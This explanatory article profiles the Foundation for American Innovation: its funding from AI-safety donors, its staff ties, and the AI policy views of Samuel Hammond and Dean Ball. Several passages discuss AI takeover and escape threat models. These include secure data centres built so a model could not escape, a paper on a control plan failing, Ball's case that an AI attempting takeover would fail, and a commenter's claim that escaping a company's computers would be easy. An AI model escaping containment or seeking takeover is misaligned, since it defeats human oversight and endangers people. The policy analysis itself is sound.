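# The Foundation for American Innovation and the AI safety community

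## The think tank, its funders and its ties to AI safety groups

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a centre-right technology think tank in Washington, D.C. Its staff write about energy, infrastructure, competition with China, the workings of Congress and artificial intelligence. Its best-known writers on AI accept that it could cause a catastrophe, but they oppose many of the laws proposed by others who share that worry. Some of the funders and research groups most concerned about AI catastrophe still support FAI or work with it. FAI also has ties to AI companies, the Trump administration and people who want faster AI development with few restraints.

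The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) existed before it took an interest in AI. It dates its founding to 2014, when it started in Silicon Valley as Lincoln Labs, later Lincoln Network, and it counts 2023 as a refounding. It was set up to hold events where technologists and Washington policymakers could meet. Zach Graves, who runs FAI, and Garrett Johnson, who co-founded it, announced the present name on 25 April 2023 in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* (Graves and Johnson, 2023). They wrote that the research team would go on studying government modernisation, breakthrough technologies and rivalry with China, but did not mention AI.

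The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023) lists AI work from that same spring: a filing on AI accountability by the economist Samuel Hammond, an essay on AI policy by Hammond and the senior fellow Jon Askonas, and a series of events on AI for congressional staff. A year later, Graves claimed in *FAI's 2023 Annual Report* (2024) that the foundation's scholars had played "a central role" in debates about effective altruism and techno-optimism.

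FAI seldom takes a position as an institution. Its "open voice policy" allows staff to endorse positions, talk to the press and disagree with each other in public, as long as they stay within the foundation's mission. An article by one fellow is therefore weak evidence of what the others think.

Its main AI writers have different backgrounds and specialties. Hammond, the chief economist and head of the AI team, previously ran social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, and before that was an economist for the Canadian government, according to MATS's *Samuel Hammond*. Dean Ball writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* and was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Daniel King works on data centres and electricity, and has argued for increased funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests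 the most capable models. Blaine Dillingham joined in early 2026 and studies surveillance and the concentration of power.

Ball has changed employers most often. From April to August 2025 he was a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a profile by a watchdog group that opposes industry influence in government, names him as the primary author of the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July; FAI calls him a co-author. After leaving government, he worked at several think tanks at once. That October, the America First Policy Institute, which Trump allies founded, introduced him as a visiting fellow in *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). He was also a senior fellow at FAI.

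### The AI safety community and effective altruism

The AI safety community consists of researchers, advocates and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Some test models for dangerous abilities, others look for ways to make models reliably do what their developers intend, and others campaign for legislation.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Many of them concluded early that AI was among the most important problems, and the movement supplied much of the first funding and many of the first recruits for AI safety. But many AI safety researchers do not consider themselves effective altruists, and much EA money goes to global health and farm animals.

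The largest EA-linked grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving*. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy first funded FAI in June 2023, about two months after its name change, recommending $552,500 for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". A second grant, of $423,500, was for the same purpose. Good Ventures dates it to July 2024 and labels it an "exit grant" in *Foundation for American Innovation*.

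An exit grant gives a recipient time to adjust when the funder does not plan to renew its support. Open Philanthropy recommended one for a group called FABRIC, meant to cover about a year of operations. According to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research*, Open Philanthropy publicly said it was ending support for another recipient, a science-policy group, because it had moved away from that field and no longer felt able to judge the work.

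Open Philanthropy published no such reason for FAI's exit grant, describing its purpose only as "operational support". The timing suggests that the exit may have followed from a decision by Open Philanthropy's main funder, Good Ventures, but this is an inference. On 14 June 2024, weeks before the award, Open Philanthropy's head, Alexander Berger, reported in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) that Good Ventures would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. Good Ventures has since become open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, which implies that it had earlier narrowed its interest in them. An exit grant doesn't necessarily mean disapproval, however. The Center for AI Safety, one of the best-known organisations in the field, received one of $1,866,559 in October 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant ay-QHBK0mk*.

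Grantmakers who worry about AI catastrophe have a clear reason to back a conservative think tank, since few of the groups they support have an audience on the right. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre policy groups working on catastrophic risk from AI, but that there were too few promising groups to fund.

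FAI's larger and steadier source of safety money has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a changing panel of evaluators reviews applications and recommends amounts. The fund's published table lists $189,000 for FAI in the second half of 2023, $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025, all for general support and all from Tallinn. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026, and the evaluators recommended $254,000 from Tallinn and $785,000 from Moskovitz. Moskovitz is Open Philanthropy's principal backer, so his money was on its way to FAI again two years after the exit grant. Together with the two Open Philanthropy grants, these awards total about $3.5 million over four years.

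The evaluators include prominent members of the AI safety community. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the blogger Scott Alexander. Their presence does not show that any of them favoured FAI. A grant from the fund is also poor evidence of agreement with the recipient, since the 2026 round that funded FAI also recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for the kind of halt that FAI's writers argue against.

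FAI's many other donors include several established conservative funders: the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, the Sarah Scaife Foundation, the Searle Freedom Trust, Stand Together Trust and DonorsTrust. Its listed supporters also include centrist and liberal foundations such as Hewlett and Packard. Its corporate supporters and event sponsors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

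FAI does not list how much each of these funders gave, and the few figures available elsewhere are modest. Grantable's *Foundation for American Innovation*, drawn from incomplete tax filings, shows $250,000 from the Beth and Ravenel Curry Foundation over 2023 and 2024. Some of the other money had nothing to do with AI. A 2023 Bradley grant paid for an app that helps parents choose schools, and the Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* records $300,000 in March 2022 for work on Congress's expertise and technology.

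Funding from AI safety donors was substantial for an organisation of FAI's size. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn together awarded it $941,500 in 2024, when its total assets were $3.7 million, according to Grantable. The comparison is only rough because assets are not income. Critics have charged that such grants bought influence, but the donor list alone is not enough to tell whether they did, because it also includes companies and foundations with different aims.

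### Joint projects

The most public collaboration was a two-day conference in Washington that began on 31 May 2025. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, organised it with FAI, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the RAND Corporation. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025), more than 150 researchers and policymakers attended. They discussed export controls on chips, safety testing, data centre security, energy supply and hardware features that could help governments verify how chips are used. Representative Bill Foster presented a bill to require location checks on chips to stop smuggling. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, also spoke, and the proposals discussed included that state's RAISE Act, which would require safety plans and outside audits from companies building the most capable models.

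This agenda helps explain why the partnership was possible. A hawkish conservative and a person worried about losing control of AI can want the same policy on export controls, chip security and electricity for different reasons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told the audience that he hoped for an alliance "between acceleration and altruism".

Hammond has a more regular role at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. MATS's *FAI AI Team* offers fellows one to two hours a week with him. The suggested projects include model legislation for regulatory sandboxes (arrangements that let companies try products under relaxed rules), designs for a system of private auditors, and ways of preventing a dangerous concentration of power. Another project would develop centre-right AI talent and place it quickly in jobs. Hammond has also recorded a podcast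 with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

Ball is linked to METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do and whether they could act dangerously on their own. METR's page *Dean Ball* lists him as an adviser, but the page was written before he moved to OpenAI. The Revolving Door Project still described the role as current after the move. If it is, Ball advises an evaluator that works with his employer.

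FAI also works with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and one of FAI's corporate supporters. FAI was one of three organisations whose experts helped Anthropic review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations, as part of its election safeguards. The only account of this work comes from FAI itself. Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team* describes the work but not what the review found. Two FAI staff members had earlier filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of War. According to a letter from the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), they argued that any American company is entitled to fair process before the government shuts it out of federal contracts on national security grounds.

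Two training programmes in Washington may matter more in the long run. The AI Policy Leadership Network, which FAI runs with CNAS and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, had almost 40 people from government, think tanks and industry in its first cohort in 2026. FAI also runs its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, an eight-week part-time course for about 20 conservative policy professionals at a time. In April 2025, Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten* mentioned the fellowship's launch, according to an index of the blog's archive titled *Foundation for American Innovation*.

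Fellows in the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) attend weekly sessions, go on a weekend retreat and write a short policy memo with a mentor's help. The listed alumni include staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, aides to Senators Josh Hawley and Todd Young, and analysts at the Heritage Foundation and RAND. The advertised topics are AI basics, defence, energy, competition with China, labour markets, and "Safety & Family", meaning AI's effects on children. Catastrophic risk is not listed as a separate topic, but the second cohort heard from experts on national security threats and on the governance of computing power. FAI now calls the course the Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

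### Accelerationists, government and OpenAI

FAI also has personal ties to people who think the AI safety community has done harm. Jon Askonas, Hammond's co-author in 2023, was a senior fellow at FAI while he sat on the board of Alliance for the Future, a Washington group formed to "oppose the escalating panic around AI". The board also included Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants AI developed faster with few restraints. Askonas has since joined the State Department's policy planning staff, according to the Revolving Door Project.

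Others have gone into government. Michael Kratsios, who joined FAI's board in May 2023, now heads the White House science office where Ball worked. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, who directed FAI's AI policy team until 2026, became a senior adviser at CAISI.

In June 2026 Ball announced in an Axios interview that he was moving to OpenAI (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). He started on 6 July as head of Strategic Futures, a new team that works on the company's public policy proposals and internal governance. The team's subjects include catastrophic risk, the effects of AI on jobs, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Ball remains a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. Graves and Bodach described the arrangement as "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit" in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*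 (2026).

Ball gave his reasons for joining OpenAI in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*. He thinks the leading AI companies are likely to shape, if not fully make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and wrote that he could not take his ideas further from outside one. He added that he would not need OpenAI's approval before publishing his newsletter and could publicly disagree with the company's positions, except on matters such as litigation and confidential plans. He still has a financial interest in OpenAI's success despite these terms, so readers of anything he has published since July 2026 have reason to keep his employer in mind, including when he signs as a fellow of FAI.

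## Which risks FAI writers accept and which rules they support

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety Five Theses on AI*, which Samuel Hammond wrote in 2024, is the broadest statement of his views. He wants the government to closely monitor the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. He considers most other proposed AI rules badly designed or premature. He thinks it would be dangerous to create a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, but that companies can still choose not to.

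Hammond supports mandatory safety tests and disclosures for the leading companies. He would identify them with a compute threshold, so the rules would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation. He concedes that computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but he favors a threshold because it is simple and exempts everyone below it. He thinks rules based on how people use AI, such as the EU's AI Act, usually apply much more broadly, though they may sound friendlier to business. He also rejects the claim that testing rules would shut out smaller competitors, since tests cost little compared with a training run of $100 million or more.

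Hammond is much less willing to regulate the rest of the field. He argues that Congress should not write a comprehensive AI law while AI is still changing, and that states should modernise their own agencies and avoid passing a patchwork of safety laws. He also expects AI to make existing laws much harsher unless governments loosen them, because legislators assumed that enforcement would be imperfect and AI could make monitoring cheap.

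He considers the spread of AI through the economy inevitable, but calls a single, unified superintelligence an "ideological goal" of two or three American companies. People could use advanced AI to cure diseases or solve fusion without building one. He thinks creating a superintelligence would be destabilising even if it were easy to make it do what its developers intend. Most of the theses are a sentence long and offer little argument, and none proposes a rule that would stop those companies from trying to build one.

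The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the theses one by one. He agreed with 71, disagreed with 23 and took no side on one. Some of the 71 are plain facts or are hedged with "may", so he estimated that he agreed with about 60% of the more substantial claims.

Mowshowitz backed every thesis on oversight of the leading labs. He pointed out that when a compute threshold is wrong, it usually covers a company that used a lot of computation on a weak model, and that this error does little harm. He also agreed that creating superintelligence would be dangerous, but doubted that the world could in practice choose not to create it.

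Mowshowitz mostly shared Hammond's preference for restraint in state legislation. He made an exception for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest models, because Congress was not acting and the bill could serve as a template for a federal law. His main practical worry was that California might refuse to defer to a federal law once one passed.

Hammond and Mowshowitz disagreed more about open models, which anyone can download and run. Hammond thought the dispute over them was mainly about Meta, which was then giving away its Llama models. He predicted that within two years frontier models would have abilities that even many supporters of openness would consider too dangerous to release. Mowshowitz gave this about a one in four chance. He thought supporters of openness had deep philosophical commitments and would not change their minds before a catastrophe. He also doubted Hammond's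 claim that restrictions on open models would badly weaken society's defences against misuse.

### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

A year before the theses, Hammond proposed a much larger role for the state, first in *Politico* and then at greater length in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private project under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and do safety research together. The government would build highly secure data centres with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. It would also let outside scientists study large models and would train models for its own use.

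Hammond borrowed his three safety tiers from the rules for biological laboratories:

| Tier | Work covered | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Research and products based on existing models | Companies carry on freely |
| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Confidential disclosure, safety tests, outside audits and no public release of the model's weights |
| Red | The largest and riskiest training runs | Only inside secure government data centres |

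A compute threshold could mark the boundaries between tiers, and officials would lower it if developers found more efficient ways to train models.

He chose the Manhattan Project as his comparison because its scientists had tried to master a dangerous technology, whereas others concerned about AI wanted to pause research. He argued that the government should deliberately train models more powerful than companies could afford, including some it had reason to think were dangerous, to learn about their abilities years in advance. He thought the government could easily pay for this, since the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money and GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train.

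Hammond accepted the risk that the project itself would produce an uncontrollable superintelligence. He preferred to test for a sudden leap in ability under controlled conditions, and thought a frightening result would provide solid evidence for shutting AI development down. But his plan works only if the data centre can contain a system that nobody yet knows how to control.

He also had a political reason to prefer a project to a regulator. He expected industries threatened by AI to take over any broad regulatory effort and steer it towards their own concerns, such as music royalties. Dean Ball shares this worry but draws a more cautious conclusion from it.

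### Ball's reasons for waiting

Ball left the White House in August 2025. On 24 September he gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, but doubted that it would be all-powerful. He also thought it unlikely that a model would turn on humanity of its own accord.

Deliberate misuse worried him more. He called catastrophic misuse "a real threat model, obviously", and most of the defences he described were against engineered pandemics. He mocked the idea that holding the terrorist liable is enough. He was also concerned about power. He said an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us", and that economic output could soar while most people lost any important role in producing it.

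He nevertheless opposes most AI regulation because early rules are hard to undo and may be designed for a future that doesn't happen. Open models are his main example. If the real danger is that a few companies become too powerful, widely available models may help prevent this, and a law written out of fear of rogue AI could destroy them. He admitted that he might be wrong and that open models might turn out to be terrible, and gave this uncertainty as a reason not to legislate yet.

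Another of his examples concerns AI that learns new skills on the job. Developers might achieve this by giving a model a much larger working memory, which would let regulators continue much as before. Or they might build models that constantly rewrite themselves as they learn, which would create different risks and require different rules. In 2025 Ball did not know which would happen, and he did not want a law that assumed either.

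Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that a government that waits for clarity may act too late. He said it could pass modest rules early and improve them with experience, and that the situation may never settle enough to give it a clear time to start. Ball replied that democratic governments are meant to react to their citizens. He said he might bet his own money on a forecast he was 60% or 70% sure of, but would want more confidence before imposing it on millions of people.

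In 2023, Hammond had argued almost the reverse, calling for government to be proactive. Their positions are closer than they sound, because Hammond wanted early investment and research more than early regulation, and Ball makes exceptions for well-understood threats. His clearest exception is encryption. Governments already have good reason to believe that quantum computers could break today's codes, so they are right to prepare new ones. He puts biological and cyber defence in roughly the same group.

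### SB 1047 and SB 53

The measures Ball supports would help across many possible futures, and Wiblin calls them "robust" in a summary of the interview. They include research into how models work internally, monitoring for misuse, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that make companies publish how they test for severe risks. He thinks all of these would be worth having even if AI never became more than a very good chatbot.

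SB 1047 did badly on this test. The bill would have imposed safety duties and legal liability on developers of the largest models, identified partly by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, and the bill's original version would also have created a body to oversee them. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

Ball attacked the first version of the bill the day after its text appeared, in an article called "California's effort to strangle AI". He thought the liability rules were premature and expected the compute threshold to become outdated. He also feared that teachers' unions, actors and therapists would press the new regulator to protect their jobs, causing it to neglect catastrophic risk. The shutdown requirement, which enraged many other opponents, bothered him less. Late amendments made his opposition more moderate,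 and he came to see a plausible case for the bill.

SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These disclosures fit Ball's test well. The public learns what companies are doing about severe risks, and the companies have to think harder about their plans because a court may later read them. Ball supported the law even though it kept a compute threshold he had tried to get removed.

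His view of the risks had also changed. About a month after the final amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. After using it, Ball concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was close. In the interview, he predicted that improved versions of such models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He also credited conversations with SB 1047's supporters, so it is hard to say how much of his shift came from the new model and how much from a milder bill.

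Ball later said that little had been lost by waiting, since no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. One year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a bill meant for rare disasters. Ball's own experience also supports Wiblin's argument, because a single product release changed his estimate of the danger within weeks, while California took another year to pass a law.

### Alternatives to a central regulator

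Ball and Hammond disagree about compute thresholds. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed regulating companies based on characteristics of the company, such as its spending on research and development. A law on catastrophic risk might cover any firm that had spent more than $1 billion developing advanced AI over the previous year or two. Companies already track this spending closely because it is tax-deductible, and the deduction also gives them little reason to understate it.

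Ball thinks the choice of threshold depends on what regulators are supervising, and he sees AI as closer to banking than to drugs. A drug regulator approves a fixed product, while a bank supervisor examines how a whole company behaves as its products change. He has worked with Fathom, a non-profit that wants private organisations to inspect AI developers under government charter, with officials auditing the inspectors. The inspectors could warn a company about a practice that breaks no rule but might become dangerous, as bank supervisors already do. Ball said he was only 65% to 70% happy with the idea.

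Ball also relies on lawsuits, especially for harms that nobody foresaw. After parents sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had discussed it at length with ChatGPT, the company announced parental controls and a system for estimating users' ages. Ball took this as a sign that liability can work without a new law. But he acknowledged that liability works poorly for the worst cases, such as an engineered pandemic. The damage could far exceed any company's assets, and a firm that would be bankrupt either way has little financial reason to take extra care. He called this the "canonical argument for regulation".

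His plan against biological attacks therefore has several layers. AI companies would monitor use and quickly alert the police. Companies that make DNA to order would check their customers and screen the requested sequences, a policy Ball worked on in government. A determined attacker could split an order into pieces too short to trigger screening, so Ball would add constant monitoring for new pathogens, cleaner indoor air and rapid vaccine production. Some attacks might still get through, but he thinks stopping every one would require intolerable state intrusion.

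### Export controls and money for testing

FAI and AI safety groups often agree on limiting chip exports to China, though for different reasons. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which are much easier to track than software. Hammond wrote in one of his theses that the most dependable ways to govern AI will involve hardware and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz agreed.

In 2026 Hammond and his colleague Daniel King called the MATCH Act the "missing piece" of America's export control strategy. That position puts them among the people Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, has attacked. Drayson says King also gave technical help with the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously to advance that bill.

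Ball's approach to China is more conciliatory. In the 80,000 Hours interview he warned that talk of permanent American dominance could be dangerous, and suggested regular exchanges between the two governments about AI capabilities and testing. In October 2026 FAI's newsletter welcomed a US–China hotline on AI.

Another shared aim is more money for CAISI, the government's testing office. Hammond and many safety researchers want the government to oversee frontier models, which requires people who can test them. King has recommended a larger budget for the office, and Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte requested $100 million for it in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Drayson counts this as progress for FAI because the request was in line with King's advice. That doesn't show that his advice led to the request, and the draft provides no money.

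### Limits on government power

FAI writers support government testing but are deeply suspicious of government control. On 29 June 2026 FAI started Frontier Legal Defense, a team of lawyers that will bring cases, file arguments in other people's cases and train specialists in AI law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026) lists the program's targets as concentrated power, government overreach and established businesses that use the law to protect their profits. Tim Hwang, FAI's general counsel and formerly Google's first global policy lead for AI, runs the program.

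FAI expects courts to settle many disputes that a deadlocked Congress will not, including how far the government may control AI companies. For its new litigation team, it wants lawyers who take rapid AI progress seriously, and it told applicants they should be able to discuss "RSPs", the policies in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. A compulsory project like the one Hammond proposed in 2023 would raise the same questions about state control that the team plans to litigate.

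Blaine Dillingham works on a related danger, that AI could let officials watch far more people at far lower cost. He has argued for a negotiated end to the long stalemate over surveillance law and presented the Government Surveillance Reform Act as a practical way to prevent AI from concentrating power. Many people in the AI safety community share that fear, but it complicates their case for strong regulation, because an agency powerful enough to stop a dangerous model could misuse that power.

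### From AI to Super Intelligence

On 2 November 2026 FAI renamed its AI programme Super Intelligence Policy. Hammond explained in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from language models to spam filters. He uses Super Intelligence for persistent, goal-directed agents that outdo human experts in several ways and may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain. He thinks today's frontier models already qualify because they work in large teams for weeks, find software flaws that people had missed for decades and make original contributions to science.

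Hammond argued that such systems need policies of their own, and that lawmakers would be wrong to treat them as a continuation of the debate over social media algorithms. The risks he cited included threats to encryption and government agencies adopting AI agents with "secret loyalties" to someone else.

His use of the word "superintelligence" has changed since 2024. In the theses, he treated it as something companies could still decide not to build. In the announcement, he describes it as largely here and says the task is to prepare policymakers for it. This is partly because the definition changed. His earlier warning was about a single unified system, while the new term includes models already in use.

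The new name also matches the Trump administration's vocabulary. On 29 September, five weeks before FAI's announcement, the president signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". For now, the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The government therefore counts a simple program that meets that definition as Super Intelligence, but FAI does not.

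Hammond recommended that this and future administrations not apply the term "SI" to "any old algorithm". He also released a browser extension that changes every "AI" on a web page to "SI", so it applies the term to any algorithm the page calls AI.

The difference could matter once Congress starts writing laws about Super Intelligence, because a broad definition would extend rules meant for frontier models to ordinary software. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The deadline was 28 November. Some federal agencies were still using "AI" in early December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

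## The arguments against a pause or a ban

Dean Ball's first objection to banning superintelligence was that any law against it would have to define it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and strong public support for it. Ball, then at FAI, criticised the statement online. Before mid-December he debated it with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute. Liron Shapira hosted the debate on his podcast, Doom Debates, and published a transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

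### Ball and Tegmark on a ban

Ball thought lawmakers would define superintelligence so broadly that they would outlaw useful systems. He gave the example of a model that had solved every outstanding problem in mathematics, sped up AI research and outdone every human lawyer and programmer. He expected such a model by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous. He also argued that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. He thought a ban would leave that work to one officially approved group, perhaps a global cartel of governments, and that this monopoly would also be dangerous.

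Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. He proposed a licensing system modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The government would list the harms it would not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. If experts thought a system could plausibly cause one of them, its developer would have to show with numbers that the risk was acceptably small. Independent scientists with no money at stake would make the decision.

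His main example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that he said had left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs. He was wrong, but the true history supports his argument better. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide and few in the United States, where the FDA had refused to approve it.

Ball doubted that this regulatory model would work for AI. Aviation regulators check specific claims about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody yet knows the equivalent claims for a system that can do almost anything. As with SB 1047, he expected other interests to capture the regulator. If the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new AI model would take over the world, he said, he would expect nine votes for "no" and would not worry much. But a panel that included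 union representatives and also considered job losses might block a model that did a lot of good. Tegmark "totally" agreed that this could happen.

Ball also repeated his argument that early rules lock in old assumptions, this time using the FDA as his example. Its trials measure average results across large groups, so they are poorly suited to treatments tailored to one patient's cancer, and the businesses that run the trials have reasons to resist change. He wanted to reform the agency rather than abolish it.

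For now, Ball preferred lawsuits against reckless or grossly negligent developers. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded the point, as he had in his 80,000 Hours interview, but he wanted to control laboratories and DNA orders because software is hard to regulate. He thought standards for general AI models would emerge gradually over a decade or more. When Tegmark asked if that might be after superintelligence arrived, Ball said, "Maybe. Yes."

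This is a serious weakness in Ball's position unless the danger is very small. Societies learned to make cars safer after people died in them, but as Tegmark pointed out, nobody proposes to learn about hydrogen bombs by selling them in supermarkets.

Ball did think the danger was very small. Shapira asked both men for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or does comparable damage. Ball put it at "0.01% or something like that". He later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious, according to *Superintelligence*, a repost of the debate by another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if companies could keep launching systems without approval. He cited a paper he had written with three MIT students, in which a popular plan for controlling superintelligence failed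 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario.

Ball and Tegmark were estimating different things. Ball's figure was the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people, while Tegmark's was the chance that people lose control if governments do nothing. Tegmark was fairly optimistic that governments would act.

They disagreed about China too. Ball said that slowing down alone would seriously harm the United States, and he doubted that other countries would join in. But his argument did not depend on this. He thought Chinese dominance would be bad, but he most feared tyranny, with a small group in control of AI and a large underclass with little power over its own life. He thought licensing would make that more likely.

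Tegmark argued that Washington confuses two races: one for economic and military power, which a country can win with AI tools it controls, and one to release a superintelligence that nobody controls. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to keep its companies out of the second race for fear of being overthrown. His evidence was mostly an anecdote from Elon Musk about warning senior Chinese officials in 2023. Neither Tegmark nor Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed the institute's statement, defended a ban by the United States alone. Labenz admitted that such a ban would carry real competitive risks.

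Tegmark and Ball disagreed less about policy than about the size of the danger. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement: before launching a system, companies would have to make a good quantitative case that it will not overthrow the government. Ball was open, depending on the details, to guarantees from AI companies about how their models perform in tests. In closing, Ball fairly remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself. Tegmark had turned to licensing within the first 15 minutes.

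### Why Ball doubts that AI could take over

Ball explained his low estimate more fully in *2023*, an essay he published in his newsletter in early 2026. Its subtitle is "Or, Why I am Not a Doomer"; "doomer" is a usually hostile word for people who think advanced AI may well destroy humanity. He begins by granting them a good deal. He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, sees no law of nature that limits it to the human level, and strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade.

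But Ball argues that intelligence is different from knowledge. Aristotle was surely more intelligent than Ball, yet Ball would beat him in a biology exam. A baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would not grow up to invent all of modern science, because most of it cannot be deduced from first principles. Scientists have to run experiments, which take time and money however clever the scientist is.

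The scientist Stephen Wolfram uses the term "computational irreducibility" for processes that nobody can predict faster than they happen. Ball's example is a dry planet about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He thinks no intelligence could say exactly where its rivers and lakes will be in 50 years without waiting to see. He expects similar limits in dealing with cells and economies. Other knowledge is hidden. Much of what the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC knows is secret, and some of it exists only in how its employees work together, so no single person could reveal it all.

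Ball concludes that an AI trying to take over the world would need capital, have to deal with complex systems it could not predict, lack hidden knowledge, and keep running into procedures that involve human oversight. He thinks these obstacles together would defeat even a superintelligence that wanted to take over and had no special safeguards. He would support a ban if he thought an AI could master molecular engineering almost overnight, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has suggested.

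The essay also gives a more hopeful argument about alignment, the work of making a model reliably follow chosen values. Ball expects companies to improve alignment for commercial reasons, because customers will not let an AI act for them unless they trust its judgement. He admits that nobody knows how well current methods will work on much more capable models. He also believes that the First Amendment protects the choice of a model's values as a form of expression, and that the government therefore may not decide what counts as alignment. This would be a strong objection to a regulator that judged a model's opinions, but a much weaker one to a regulator that tested whether a model could help make a pathogen.

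### What the critics answered

Most of the critics agreed that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, but they denied that it would need to be all-powerful to be dangerous. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, compares AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should ask what it will be able to do in a year. If AI comes to run armies, biological laboratories and most workplaces, it will already have much of what Ball says it would lack. Ball himself imagines a future model so embedded in American infrastructure that people can hardly picture life without it. Yudkowsky may be wrong about overnight molecular engineering, but an AI would not need it to make a biological weapon.

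One commenter liked these points but wanted the author to try to understand Ball's position "instead of just attacking it". The commenter thought the real question was how far intelligence translates into useful work, and whether the steps to a catastrophe are too hard for even a very intelligent system. Killing everyone with a pandemic might be too hard, the commenter thought, but persuading people or escaping from a company's computers clearly was not. The author later corrected a claim that Ball "totally rules out" extinction, since Ball had called it highly unlikely.

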